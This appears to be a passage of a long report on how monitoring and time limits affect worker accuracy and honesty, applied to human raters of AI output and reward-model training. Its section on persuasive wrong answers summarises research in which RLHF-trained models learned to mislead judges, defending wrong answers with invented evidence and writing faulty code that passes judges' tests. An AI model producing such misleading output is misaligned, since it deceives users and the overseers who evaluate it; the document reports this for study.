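Jeffrey Stanton and a colleague, Julian, tested quantity and quality within the same job in an experiment published in 2002. Personnel Today's *Big Brother technique does not bring best results* (2001) reports that volunteers did computer tasks after being told that the researchers were monitoring both. Cues on the screen then showed which of the two the researchers were observing at the time. People concentrated on that one, and productivity fell when the cue was for quality, while quality fell when the cue was for quantity.

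These volunteers knew that both speed and accuracy counted, and they still followed the cue. Instructions to be careful may therefore do little if the only number on raters' screens is a countdown. The result also means that a rating company that monitors quality would have to accept slower work.

It is hard to say how large such shifts would be in a job that lasts for months, where a supervisor may eventually notice sloppy work. But ordinary offices also show signs of a bias towards quantity. *Computerized performance monitoring systems* (Irving, Higgins and Safayeni, 1986) compared 50 clerical workers under computerised monitoring with 94 in similar jobs without it. Respondents thought that monitoring raised productivity and gave a more accurate and complete picture of their work, but also that managers put too much weight on quantity and too little on quality in judging people. These are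 only the workers' beliefs, but the bias they described is plausible because a computer can count documents much more easily than it can judge their quality.

### Patent examiners with less and less time

The best field evidence on speed and accuracy comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. An examiner spends an average of only 19 hours on each application, which includes reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing up any objections and answering the applicant's arguments. The office sets time allowances for this work and enforces them through a quota it checks every two weeks.

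Patent examiners get less time per application as they climb the government pay scale. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cuts the time by roughly 10 to 15%. One junior examiner described the result as "essentially fighting for my life" in a report that the patent office commissioned in 2010.

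*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to study what happens when skilled people have less time to judge. The study matched more than a million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012 with the career records of about 9,000 examiners.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same examiner at an earlier grade, rather than with junior colleagues, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more lenient. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group that covers one technology, so a promoted examiner should not start receiving better inventions. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of a promotion from that of experience.

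The examiners approved more applications after every promotion. Moving from GS-7 to GS-9 raised an examiner's grant rate by 3.8 percentage points, and by GS-14 it was 18.6 points higher than at GS-7. With years of experience held constant, the total rise was 10.3 points. The office granted 68% of the applications in the data, so even a 10.3-point rise is large.

Some evidence suggests that the extra approvals came from less thorough work. A US patent lists related earlier inventions, some supplied by the applicant and some found by the examiner. On average, examiners found 55% of them, and Frakes and Wasserman treat this share as a rough measure of how hard an examiner searched. The share fell as examiners' time shrank. The measure is imperfect because it covers only granted patents, and promotions changed which applications were granted. But examiners with less time also became less likely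 to reject an invention as obvious, the kind of rejection that takes the most work. An examiner needs only one earlier document to show that an invention is not new, but usually has to combine several to show that it is obvious.

To find out whether the higher grant rate meant that examiners were granting patents they should have refused, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Of the inventions patented in the US, the European office had approved 60% and the Japanese office 64%. After a promotion cut an examiner's time per application, the patents that the examiner granted were less likely to succeed at these offices.

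### Other explanations for the extra patents

Examiners' grant rates tend to jump at a promotion and eventually fall, a pattern that is hard to explain by experience alone. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) shows that more experienced examiners cite fewer earlier inventions, grant more patents, and more often grant them without raising any objection. Perhaps they become more relaxed, or better at recognising a good application, but then the grant rate should keep rising between promotions. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more granted patents at a rate more than five points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need to do so.

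The same pattern suggests that higher pay isn't the cause, since examiners also get raises within a grade. The office also doesn't seem to promote people for approving a lot, since those who rose fastest were stricter by nature than those who rose slowly.

A more serious difficulty is that the top promotions reduce supervision as well as time. A more senior examiner must sign off junior examiners' decisions, but a promotion within GS-13 lets examiners sign their first decisions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. They might approve more because their work is checked less. That can't explain the rise in approvals after earlier promotions, which cut time but leave supervision unchanged. With experience held constant, those promotions account for 6.6 of the 10.3 points. The remaining 3.7 points could be due to less time, less supervision or both.

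Separating experience from promotion also depends on examiners who stayed at one grade for a while, and few stay long at the lowest grades. The estimates may therefore describe examiners who were promoted slowly better than those promoted quickly, although the pattern continues at the higher grades, where most examiners spend years.

Forecasts based on the study call for more caution. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports the researchers' argument that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. That is close to their larger estimate, which does not fully separate the effects of promotion and experience. Their smaller estimate suggests a drop of about 10 points.

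Matcham's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* gives a more favourable view of the examiners. Its model of the negotiation between examiners and applicants implies that the office screens applications fairly well, largely because examiners are well motivated. This is compatible with an effect of time pressure, since good motivation can keep the general standard high while tighter limits lower it. In the worked example, a worker with m = 1 still does some checking at b = 1.5, but only half as much as at b = 1.

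### Approving is quicker than finding a fault

Hurried examiners lean towards approval because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it must grant it. Without that presumption, time pressure might lead them to reject good inventions as often as they accept bad ones. Approving an application takes almost no justification, but to reject one the examiner has to do a search, make a comparison and write an argument, and then spend still more time if the applicant disputes it.

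A reviewer looking for faults in AI outputs is in much the same position. To report a bug in a long program, the reviewer has to find it, confirm that it is real and explain it, whereas reporting that the program looks fine takes one click. If the reviewer runs out of time with half the program unread, the natural answer is that there is no problem.

A simple measure of accuracy can hide how many more serious faults reviewers miss when they rush. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs contain a serious fault. A careful reviewer who finds 4 of them and raises no false alarms judges 99 outputs correctly. A rushed reviewer who finds only 2, also with no false alarms, still judges 97 correctly. Accuracy falls by two percentage points, but the number of missed faults triples from 1 to 3.

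The comparison with patent examiners is weaker for a rater who chooses between two answers, because neither answer is the default. Haste has no obvious tendency to favor one over the other, though it may favor whichever looks better at a glance. Patent examiners are also salaried civil servants with years of training, while many raters are freelancers who can lose a project with little warning. And a rating company can choose its own rule for doubtful cases, which the law sets for examiners. It could, for example, ask reviewers to list what they checked before approving, which would remove some of the advantage of a quick approval.

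### When somebody also checks quality

The Patent Office inspects its examiners' work, but much of this inspection is weak. Patent Progress (2018), an advocacy site, describes an annual review in which a supervisor checks at least four of each examiner's decisions. The office divides the errors found by the total number of decisions the examiner issued, not the number checked. An examiner who issued 73 decisions and got all four checked decisions wrong would have an error rate below 5.5%, which the office rates as "commendable".

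Examiners seem to become more demanding when a review affects their own careers. Before they can sign decisions alone, they go through a trial period in which the office inspects more of their work. Patent Progress reports that approvals fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% of their actions during this period, then rebounded when it ended. Fewer approvals are not necessarily better, since an examiner under review may play it safe by rejecting too much. The rebound also complicates the grant-rate study, because some of the increase after the top promotions may be a return to normal after a stricter period.

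Quality checks can help even when pay depends only on quantity. In a Kenyan field experiment by Jensen and colleagues, 113 workers did a form of data labelling. They photographed grazing land and recorded whether each picture showed grass, trees or bushes, earning between $0.05 and $0.40 per submission. Every five days, their supervisor called 34 randomly chosen workers and told them how many of the previous day's photos were poor and how many times they had got the grass wrong. Another 34 got calls about only how much they had submitted and how many submissions they had marked as containing grass, and 45 got no calls.

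High-quality submissions per day rose by about 8% among workers whose calls covered the quality of their work, fell by about 4% among those who got no calls, and did not change significantly among those whose calls left quality out. The photos improved even in ways that the supervisor had not mentioned. The researchers attribute the gain to greater job satisfaction, which in the model would be a rise in m. Some of the gain in the daily figure probably came from workers staying in the job longer, because days without submissions counted as zero.

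But the labels did not get more accurate. The workers' answers about grass agreed with those of outside reviewers only about 61% of the time before and during the calls, and the feedback made no clear difference. Brown grass is hard to tell from bare soil in a photo. Taking a sharper picture mainly requires some care, but identifying what is in it also requires skill, and workers can learn little of that skill from a phone call.

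The pay scheme also made the multitask problem unusually mild. Workers could earn money for at most ten submissions a day, at least an hour apart, and a submission took well under an hour, so nobody had to hurry to earn the maximum. A platform that pays by the task could similarly cap paid tasks at the number a careful rater can manage, although raters who are both fast and careful would lose income.

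Call centres are another example of monitoring aimed at quality. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) compared how often employers monitored their staff with how well the staff performed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* describes an analysis of more than 4,200 calls by 248 employees, in which an outside company scored qualities such as enthusiastic tone and adherence to company procedures. The more often the centre monitored employees, the better they scored. This is a correlation, and enthusiasm is easier to assess than the soundness of a rater's judgment.

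### Why the meta-analyses found no trade-off

All this seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, in which monitoring had almost no correlation with the quantity or quality of work. If measuring speed harms accuracy, monitored people should be faster and less accurate on average.

Most of the studies did not measure and reward speed alone. Many of the laboratory experiments attached no pay or other consequences to the results, so participants had less reason to neglect any part of the task. The result for the few samples with a performance target combines speed and accuracy, so it cannot show whether people gave up one for the other.

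The effects of different kinds of monitoring may also cancel out. Stanton and Julian's volunteers became more productive or more careful depending on the cue, and averaging the two conditions would hide much of the change. Siegel and colleagues mention this experiment as one reason good and bad effects might offset each other. But there is a limit to how much cancellation can explain. The effects of monitoring varied only modestly from study to study, so large shifts in either direction would have to be rare.

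The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues compared people who were monitored with people who were not, whereas Frakes and Wasserman's patent study followed people who always worked under a quota, which became harder to meet. A generous time limit may do no harm because people finish their checking before it runs out. Once the limit is tight enough to interrupt them, every further cut reduces accuracy. A study that recorded only whether the Patent Office monitored its examiners would have missed this effect, because examiners were monitored at every grade.

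## What do time limits do to ratings of AI output?

A rater who checks a chatbot's answer may have five minutes, sometimes with no pay for extra time, while a patent examiner has ten hours or more for each application. Many raters believe these limits make them less accurate, but in some experiments short limits did no harm or even helped. Whether a limit makes ratings worse depends on the task and on whether hurried raters make the same mistakes as each other.

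### How an AET affects pay

The consequences for a rater who exceeds a task's average estimated time (AET) vary between companies. The most detailed accounts come from interviews in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

A worker at Telus, a contractor that rates content for Google, said that paid time is capped at each task's average estimated time (AET). A rater who spends ten minutes on a video with a five-minute AET is paid for five. At $14 an hour, the rater earns $1.17 for the task, an effective wage of $7 an hour.

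A former Outlier worker described tasks that expire. A rater who goes over a one-hour limit, for example, gets nothing. On one project, workers had two hours to make an AI model misbehave, and those who failed also got nothing. An expiring task creates a stronger incentive to stop checking than a cap on paid time does, because a rater who runs over loses the whole fee instead of just working the extra minutes for free. A rater who is still checking at minute 58 can secure the fee by submitting whatever is there.

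An AET can also determine who keeps their job. One contractor on Google projects called it "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs. Another recalled a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose the work.

Even an accurate average is too short for some tasks. Suppose nine tasks in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 14, for an average of five. A rater who is paid for time worked, up to the AET, is paid for 41 of the 50 minutes, and all nine unpaid minutes come from the difficult task. If the company instead pays a flat five minutes per task, the rater is paid for all 50 minutes but still gains by rushing the difficult task. An AET based on the times of raters who are already rushing would tend to shrink. The workers do not explain in their accounts how companies set the AET.

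### What US raters report

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of them felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or escalated them to someone else at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so every week. It is unclear whether these last two figures cover everyone surveyed or only workers with AETs.

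Skipping a task is better than guessing, but it changes which raters judge which answers. If careful raters skip the longest answers, those answers go to raters who are willing to judge them in five minutes.

The survey can't show how common the problem is among raters in general. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks after trying out the questions on union members, so workers with grievances were probably more likely to take part. Both organisations campaign for better conditions. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another. Above all, the survey measures what raters think of their own accuracy, and nobody checked their ratings.

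Still, the complaint is older than the survey and fits at least one company's written instructions. *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, a Popular Science article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that people rating Google's Bard chatbot in 2023 sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer. Google's guidelines included the line, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example was about the dosage of a blood pressure drug.

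### Experiments in which short limits worked

The best evidence against the raters' complaint comes from research on search engines. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked online workers how relevant news articles were to a search topic and compared their answers with those of trained assessors. They found that a time limit improved the workers' judgments, and that 25 to 30 seconds per article worked best.

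Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a fuller account that makes the result look less like an argument for AETs. The researchers measured agreement with the assessors by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When they pooled the votes of five American workers, kappa was 0.50 without a limit and 0.61 with a 30-second one. But in the 30-second condition, the article stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and workers couldn't answer sooner. With no limit, the median worker took about 13 seconds per article, so this condition made most workers look for longer than they would have chosen. In an earlier experiment, workers could answer as soon as they liked, and American workers' kappa was 0.47 with a 30-second limit and 0.49 with a 15-second one, no better than without a limit. Those limits seemed to help somewhat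 on a cruder comparison, with assessors who had only marked articles as relevant or not.

The thesis also tested ways to divide a fixed 150 seconds of work on each article, from 25 workers with six seconds each to three workers with 50 seconds each. Five or six workers with 25 to 30 seconds each did best, although the exact optimum is uncertain. Among Americans, kappa was 0.60 at about 21 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.54 at 37.5, which looks more like noise than a smooth peak. Quality was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general topics better than technical ones.

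Much faster labelling can work if the task is simple enough. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. At this speed people press late and miss things. The researchers told workers to expect this, showed each worker the images in a different random order, and used a statistical model of reaction times to work out which image each key press referred to.

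Five workers at this speed spent a total of half a second on each image, compared with 5.1 seconds for three workers going at their own pace. Precision, the share of flagged images that showed the target, was 97% for both groups. Recall, the share of target images that workers flagged, was 81% for the fast group and 96% for the self-paced group. Ten fast workers also reached 96% recall, with about a fifth of the self-paced group's labour.

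Recall fell further when the task required more understanding. Five fast workers found 94% of the dogs but only 74% of the pictures of people eating breakfast. Even a picture of someone eating breakfast is much easier to recognise at a glance than a false claim in a long answer, so these experiments support tight time limits for simple labels more than for the work that AI companies now buy.

### Several quick judgments or one slow one?

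Suppose a rater has to decide which of two answers is correct, and the chance of getting it right after t minutes is

accuracy = 1 − 0.5·exp(−t/5)

A rater who spends no time on a comparison is guessing and is right half the time. Accuracy rises to 82% after five minutes and 97.5% after 15. In an hour, a rater can therefore do 12 comparisons at 82% accuracy or four at 97.5%.

The company could give each comparison to several quick raters and take the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely, three quick raters reach 91% accuracy. That is much better than one quick rater, but it takes 15 minutes of work in total, and one careful rater would reach 97.5% in the same time. Matching the careful rater would take seven quick raters and 35 minutes of work.

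With this formula, the majority vote of three quick raters is always wrong more often than one rater who takes three times as long. If a quick rater takes time t and x is exp(−t/5), the quick rater's error rate is x/2 and the slow rater's is x³/2. The majority of three quick raters is wrong with probability (3x² − x³)/4, which is larger than x³/2 whenever x is less than 1.

A majority vote of quick raters is more accurate than one slow rater when extra time stops helping. Suppose the slow rater never gets above 88%, perhaps because people sometimes misread the instructions and don't notice however long they look. If three quick raters are each right 82% of the time and make their mistakes on different comparisons, their majority vote is right 91% of the time, using the same 15 minutes in total. The relevance judgments were somewhat like this, because quality stopped rising after about 30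 seconds.

Even without voting, quick judgments can be the better choice if the company wants many different comparisons to train a reward model. When errors are random, a common approximation is that the information in a label is proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the label's accuracy. Twelve quick labels then carry about as much information as 4.8 perfect ones, and four slow labels about as much as 3.6. An hour of quick rating would therefore give the reward model about a third more information than an hour of slow rating, even though more than two of the 12 quick labels are wrong.

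All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that one comparison in ten contains a fault that raters can find in 15 minutes but not in five, so every hurried rater gets that comparison wrong. A single hurried rater can still be right 82% of the time overall, so the company would see no difference until it added more raters.

| Raters and time per comparison | Total minutes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if one comparison in ten fools every hurried rater |
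| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One for 5 minutes | 5 | 82% | 82% |
| Three for 5 minutes each | 15 | 91% | 88% |
| Seven for 5 minutes each | 35 | 97.5% | 90% |
| One for 15 minutes | 15 | 97.5% | 97.5% |

If quick raters share the same errors, adding more of them can't raise accuracy above 90%. The raters all agree on the comparisons that fool everyone, so those wrong labels look the most reliable.

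### Which mistakes do raters share?

The fast image experiment contained both kinds of error. Because each worker saw the images in a different order, lapses of attention made different workers miss different dogs. But random ordering cannot make a strange-looking dog easier to recognise, and 72% of the images that workers missed were atypical examples of their category. Krishna and colleagues warn that a dataset built this way could include dalmatians but leave out otterhounds.

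The method did worst when the researchers asked workers to react to images without a dog. Recall was only 31%, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per image to raise it to 90%. A person can notice a dog at a glance, but has to look over the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. A reviewer who has to confirm that a long answer contains no errors has the same problem, with far more material to check.

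Adding reviewers who check things in the same way helps little, because they will miss the same things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent writing code. They felt confident but missed defects that gave no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular program.

The clearest example of a shared error in rating text is trust in a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had AI models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. One group of online workers rated the quality of each output from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

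The workers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), but this doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' checks is better evidence of bias, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

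These raters were paying attention. When Hosking and colleagues inserted an answer to a different question in a related test, workers rated it below the proper answer more than 97% of the time. The study set no time limits, so it does not show that haste makes people trust a confident tone more, though that seems likely because checking facts takes time and judging tone does not. Since the bias appeared without time limits, a longer AET would not necessarily remove it.

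### How shared errors enter a reward model

Suppose raters compare a correct answer that sounds hesitant with a wrong answer that sounds confident. Three in ten find the error and choose the correct answer, and the other seven run out of time before finding it.

If those seven choose at random, the correct answer still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin. If they all choose the confident answer, the wrong answer wins 70% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 0.85 points higher than the correct one.

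From thousands of such pairs, a reward model can also learn to give higher scores for a confident tone, or whatever else hurried raters rely on, in answers that no human has seen. Training then pushes the chatbot towards those traits. The usual test of a reward model is whether it predicts the choices of raters whose data it was not trained on. This test will not reveal the problem if those raters were hurried too.

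Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. The models also differed in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### An experiment on persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on signals derived from human judgments, then measured how well people could judge the results. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that uses a reward model. The experiment is now old, and its models were small even then, with about seven billion parameters, but few other studies have examined both how people's habits shape a trained model and how well people can then judge its output.

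One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The researchers trained one model on evaluations by people who had no time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The other task was programming. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

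The time limits applied only after the training. New judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a passage was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was. They earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
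| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, untimed human evaluations | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges approved more outputs after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena case.

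The result arose because wrong outputs became harder to catch, not because judges made less effort. On the passages, judges used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models argued for wrong answers about the passages more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In programming, the trained model's code was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, whereas wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first test.

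Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The experiment did not test whether rushed ratings produce deceptive models, and one of the misleading models was trained on data from people who had no time limit. The programming result is closer to the worry about AETs, because the reward was based on a shortcut that people take when checking code. Chatbot Arena votes may be hasty too, since the researchers say people often spend only a minute or so on such feedback.

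The three-minute limit probably affected how well the judges performed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, so a judge would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish. The answer key came from people without a time limit, which suggests that readers with enough time could find the right answers. But the experiment did not vary the limit, so it cannot show how many mistakes more time would have prevented.

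### What newer studies add

Later work has supported Wen and colleagues' central finding. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test built around a marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

The evidence on rating speed is less clear. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) timed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the students (measured by kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label, possibly from fatigue. They also got faster, from about 20 seconds a tweet in training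 to under nine. But they sped up mostly early on, while agreement was still high, and the students disagreed no more about tweets they labelled quickly than about the rest.

The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the long gaps with exams and deadlines. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were sitting together and talking, although they could not see each other's labels in the software. Either way, a timer would not have caught the decline. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, and labelling a tweet takes much less reading than comparing two chatbot answers.

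Fast raters are not necessarily careless on longer texts either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Leaving out the fastest rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. This is weak evidence that speed was harmless, because the raters agreed poorly with each other anyway. But it shows how badly one AET can fit different people. A five-minute limit would have given the fastest rater almost three times their typical time, while the slowest would have run over on most pairs.

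The time a rater takes can also be useful data. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses it as an extra signal when training a reward model. The paper builds on psychological research that links faster decisions to stronger preferences, so a quick choice may mean that one answer was obviously better. An AET that hurries everyone would make quick choices harder to interpret, because some would reflect the deadline.

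AI models now do much of the comparing, but they also tend to prefer longer answers, as hurried people do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared AI judges with human raters in several languages and found that the AI judges favored longer answers by 4.7 percentage points more than people did, on average. When people called a pair a tie but the AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The human raters also showed this preference, choosing the longer answer in 85.6% of cases when judging relevance in Hindi. Some of this may be good judgment, since a thorough explanation is usually longer than a vague one, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out.

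None of these studies randomly assigned different time limits to raters of AI output and then trained models on their judgments, which would be the most direct test of what AETs do.

There is good evidence, however, that the time a careful judgment needs depends on the tools. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked legal cases with an AI system's help were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than without it and took about 26% less time. Better tools don't always have both effects. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people using a new interface to check the work of AI agents found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that looked only at its timers would see faster work in both cases and might cut the AET in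 both.

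## Does monitoring make workers more honest or better at hiding?

A rater who is short of time can hurry or cheat, for example by claiming hours they did not work or ticking a box to say they checked a source they never opened. Employers often install monitoring to stop such cheating. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that people break rules when the gain is larger than the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty. Monitoring raises that chance, so it should reduce cheating, an effect economists call deterrence.

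There is good evidence from call centres and restaurants that monitoring deters dishonesty. But in other experiments, monitored people cheated more, or did the monitored task properly and neglected something else, and some workers put their effort into looking honest.

### Audits of made-up pledges

The best experiment on deterrence at work is by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002). According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, it covered 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations for non-profits. The employees earned more when more people pledged, so they had a reason to record pledges that nobody had made.

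The company checked for false pledges by calling back some of the supposed donors. During the experiment, it secretly kept checking at a high rate but varied how many false pledges it reported to the call centres. Checking therefore seemed to the workers to become stricter or laxer, while the researchers could still count the false pledges.

When checking appeared to slacken, a significant share of the workers invented more pledges, as Becker's theory predicts. But a substantial share did not change their behavior, even though they could probably have got away with inventing more. The difference was related to how workers felt about the company, and those who thought it treated them fairly did not respond to the change.

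This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the apparent audit rate and measured cheating directly, rather than asking people about it. But all of these employees already worked under audits, so the experiment shows what happens when a company appears to check less. It can't show whether the first audits had made anyone less honest. Any workers who had stopped caring about honesty when the company began to call donors back would have appeared in the data as people who cheat when they can.

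### Software that catches waiters stealing

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied what happened when 392 American restaurants in five chains introduced monitoring. In the most common theft in their data, known as the wagon wheel, a customer pays for a drink and leaves, and the waiter uses the computer to move that drink to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same thing and pockets the difference. Other waiters cancel a sale after the customer has paid in cash.

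The restaurants installed a program called Restaurant Guard, which looks for these patterns and sends managers a weekly report naming the waiters involved. The vendor's installation team set the schedule, so the installation dates had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues compared restaurants that had the program with those still waiting for it. They could also measure theft before installation, because the vendor ran the program on old sales records.

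Detected theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The amount is small because the program reports only blatant cases, to avoid accusing honest people. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although the researchers could not follow every restaurant that long.

The effect on sales was much larger. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. Tips rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 14.8% of the bill, which suggests that service improved. As a check, Pierce and colleagues repeated the analysis 60 times with randomly assigned false installation dates. None of these runs showed an effect on revenue as large as the one found with the real dates.

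Pierce and colleagues think that waiters who could no longer steal tried to earn more in tips instead. In that case the multitask problem helped the employer, because effort moved from theft to selling. The program may also have stopped a lot of theft that was too subtle for it to report, so more of what customers paid was recorded as revenue. Both explanations could be true. Existing staff sold $2.02 more per hour, which would bring in about 30 cents in tips, but their detected theft fell by only five or six cents an hour. If they were replacing lost income, they had probably been stealing far more than the program reported.

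Harder work can explain only part of the extra revenue. Each restaurant had about 15 waiters working an average of 22 hours a week, so an extra $2.02 per hour from each waiter comes to roughly $700 a week. Much of the rest may reflect longer hours, since waiters with no record of theft worked 2.25 more hours a week after the installation. The researchers suggest managers moved shifts to the more honest staff.

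Managers rarely fired the waiters named in the reports. Too many were stealing to replace them all, and some managers worried that an accusation would cause resentment. Most managers seem to have mentioned the program to staff in a general way, or announced it before it caught anyone. Waiters with a record of theft became more likely to leave, apparently by choice, but most of the improvement came from people who stayed. The version of *Cleaning House* published in 2015 reaches the same conclusion.

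A rating company would find this hard to copy because Restaurant Guard recorded the theft itself, and waiters could make up the money honestly. A rater who can no longer pad a timesheet has no honest way to replace that income if the platform pays a flat hourly rate and does not reward better judgments.

### Monitored employees who broke more rules

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) summarises the best-known evidence that monitoring can backfire, which comes from two studies.

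The first study surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property, stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. Thiel told Brink News that the correlation was strong, but Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis found only a weak one. The correlation may also arise because employers watch more closely where people misbehave.

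In their second study, an experiment, Thiel and colleagues recruited another 200 US employees to do a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those who believed they were being watched cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues explain this by arguing that monitoring weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling that their actions are their own. In the experiment, monitored people were more likely than unmonitored people to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for their behavior, and less likely to take responsibility themselves. Psychologists use the term "moral disengagement" for the general process by which people who would normally feel bad about cheating come to see it as somebody else's concern. A rater might think, "They record my whole screen, so if this mattered they would have stopped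 me."

People who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of agency under monitoring, and so less likely to break rules. The call-centre workers who kept recording pledges honestly when there was less checking also tended to think well of their employer.

It is less clear how far the experiment applies to a real job. People who cheat while they think someone is watching presumably don't expect to be punished. The waiters, by contrast, depended on their jobs and knew that their manager would see their names in a report. Participants in a one-off online experiment have little to lose, so the experiment can show that monitoring weakens conscience, but not whether this effect outweighs the fear of losing one's income.

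### The hidden costs of control

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) designed a simple game to find out whether control makes people less willing to help. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent can give up any number of points, x, and the principal receives twice as many:

agent's payoff = 120 − x

principal's payoff = 2x

A purely selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the game. Agents stated what they would give in each case, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to trust and to control.

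| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given under control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
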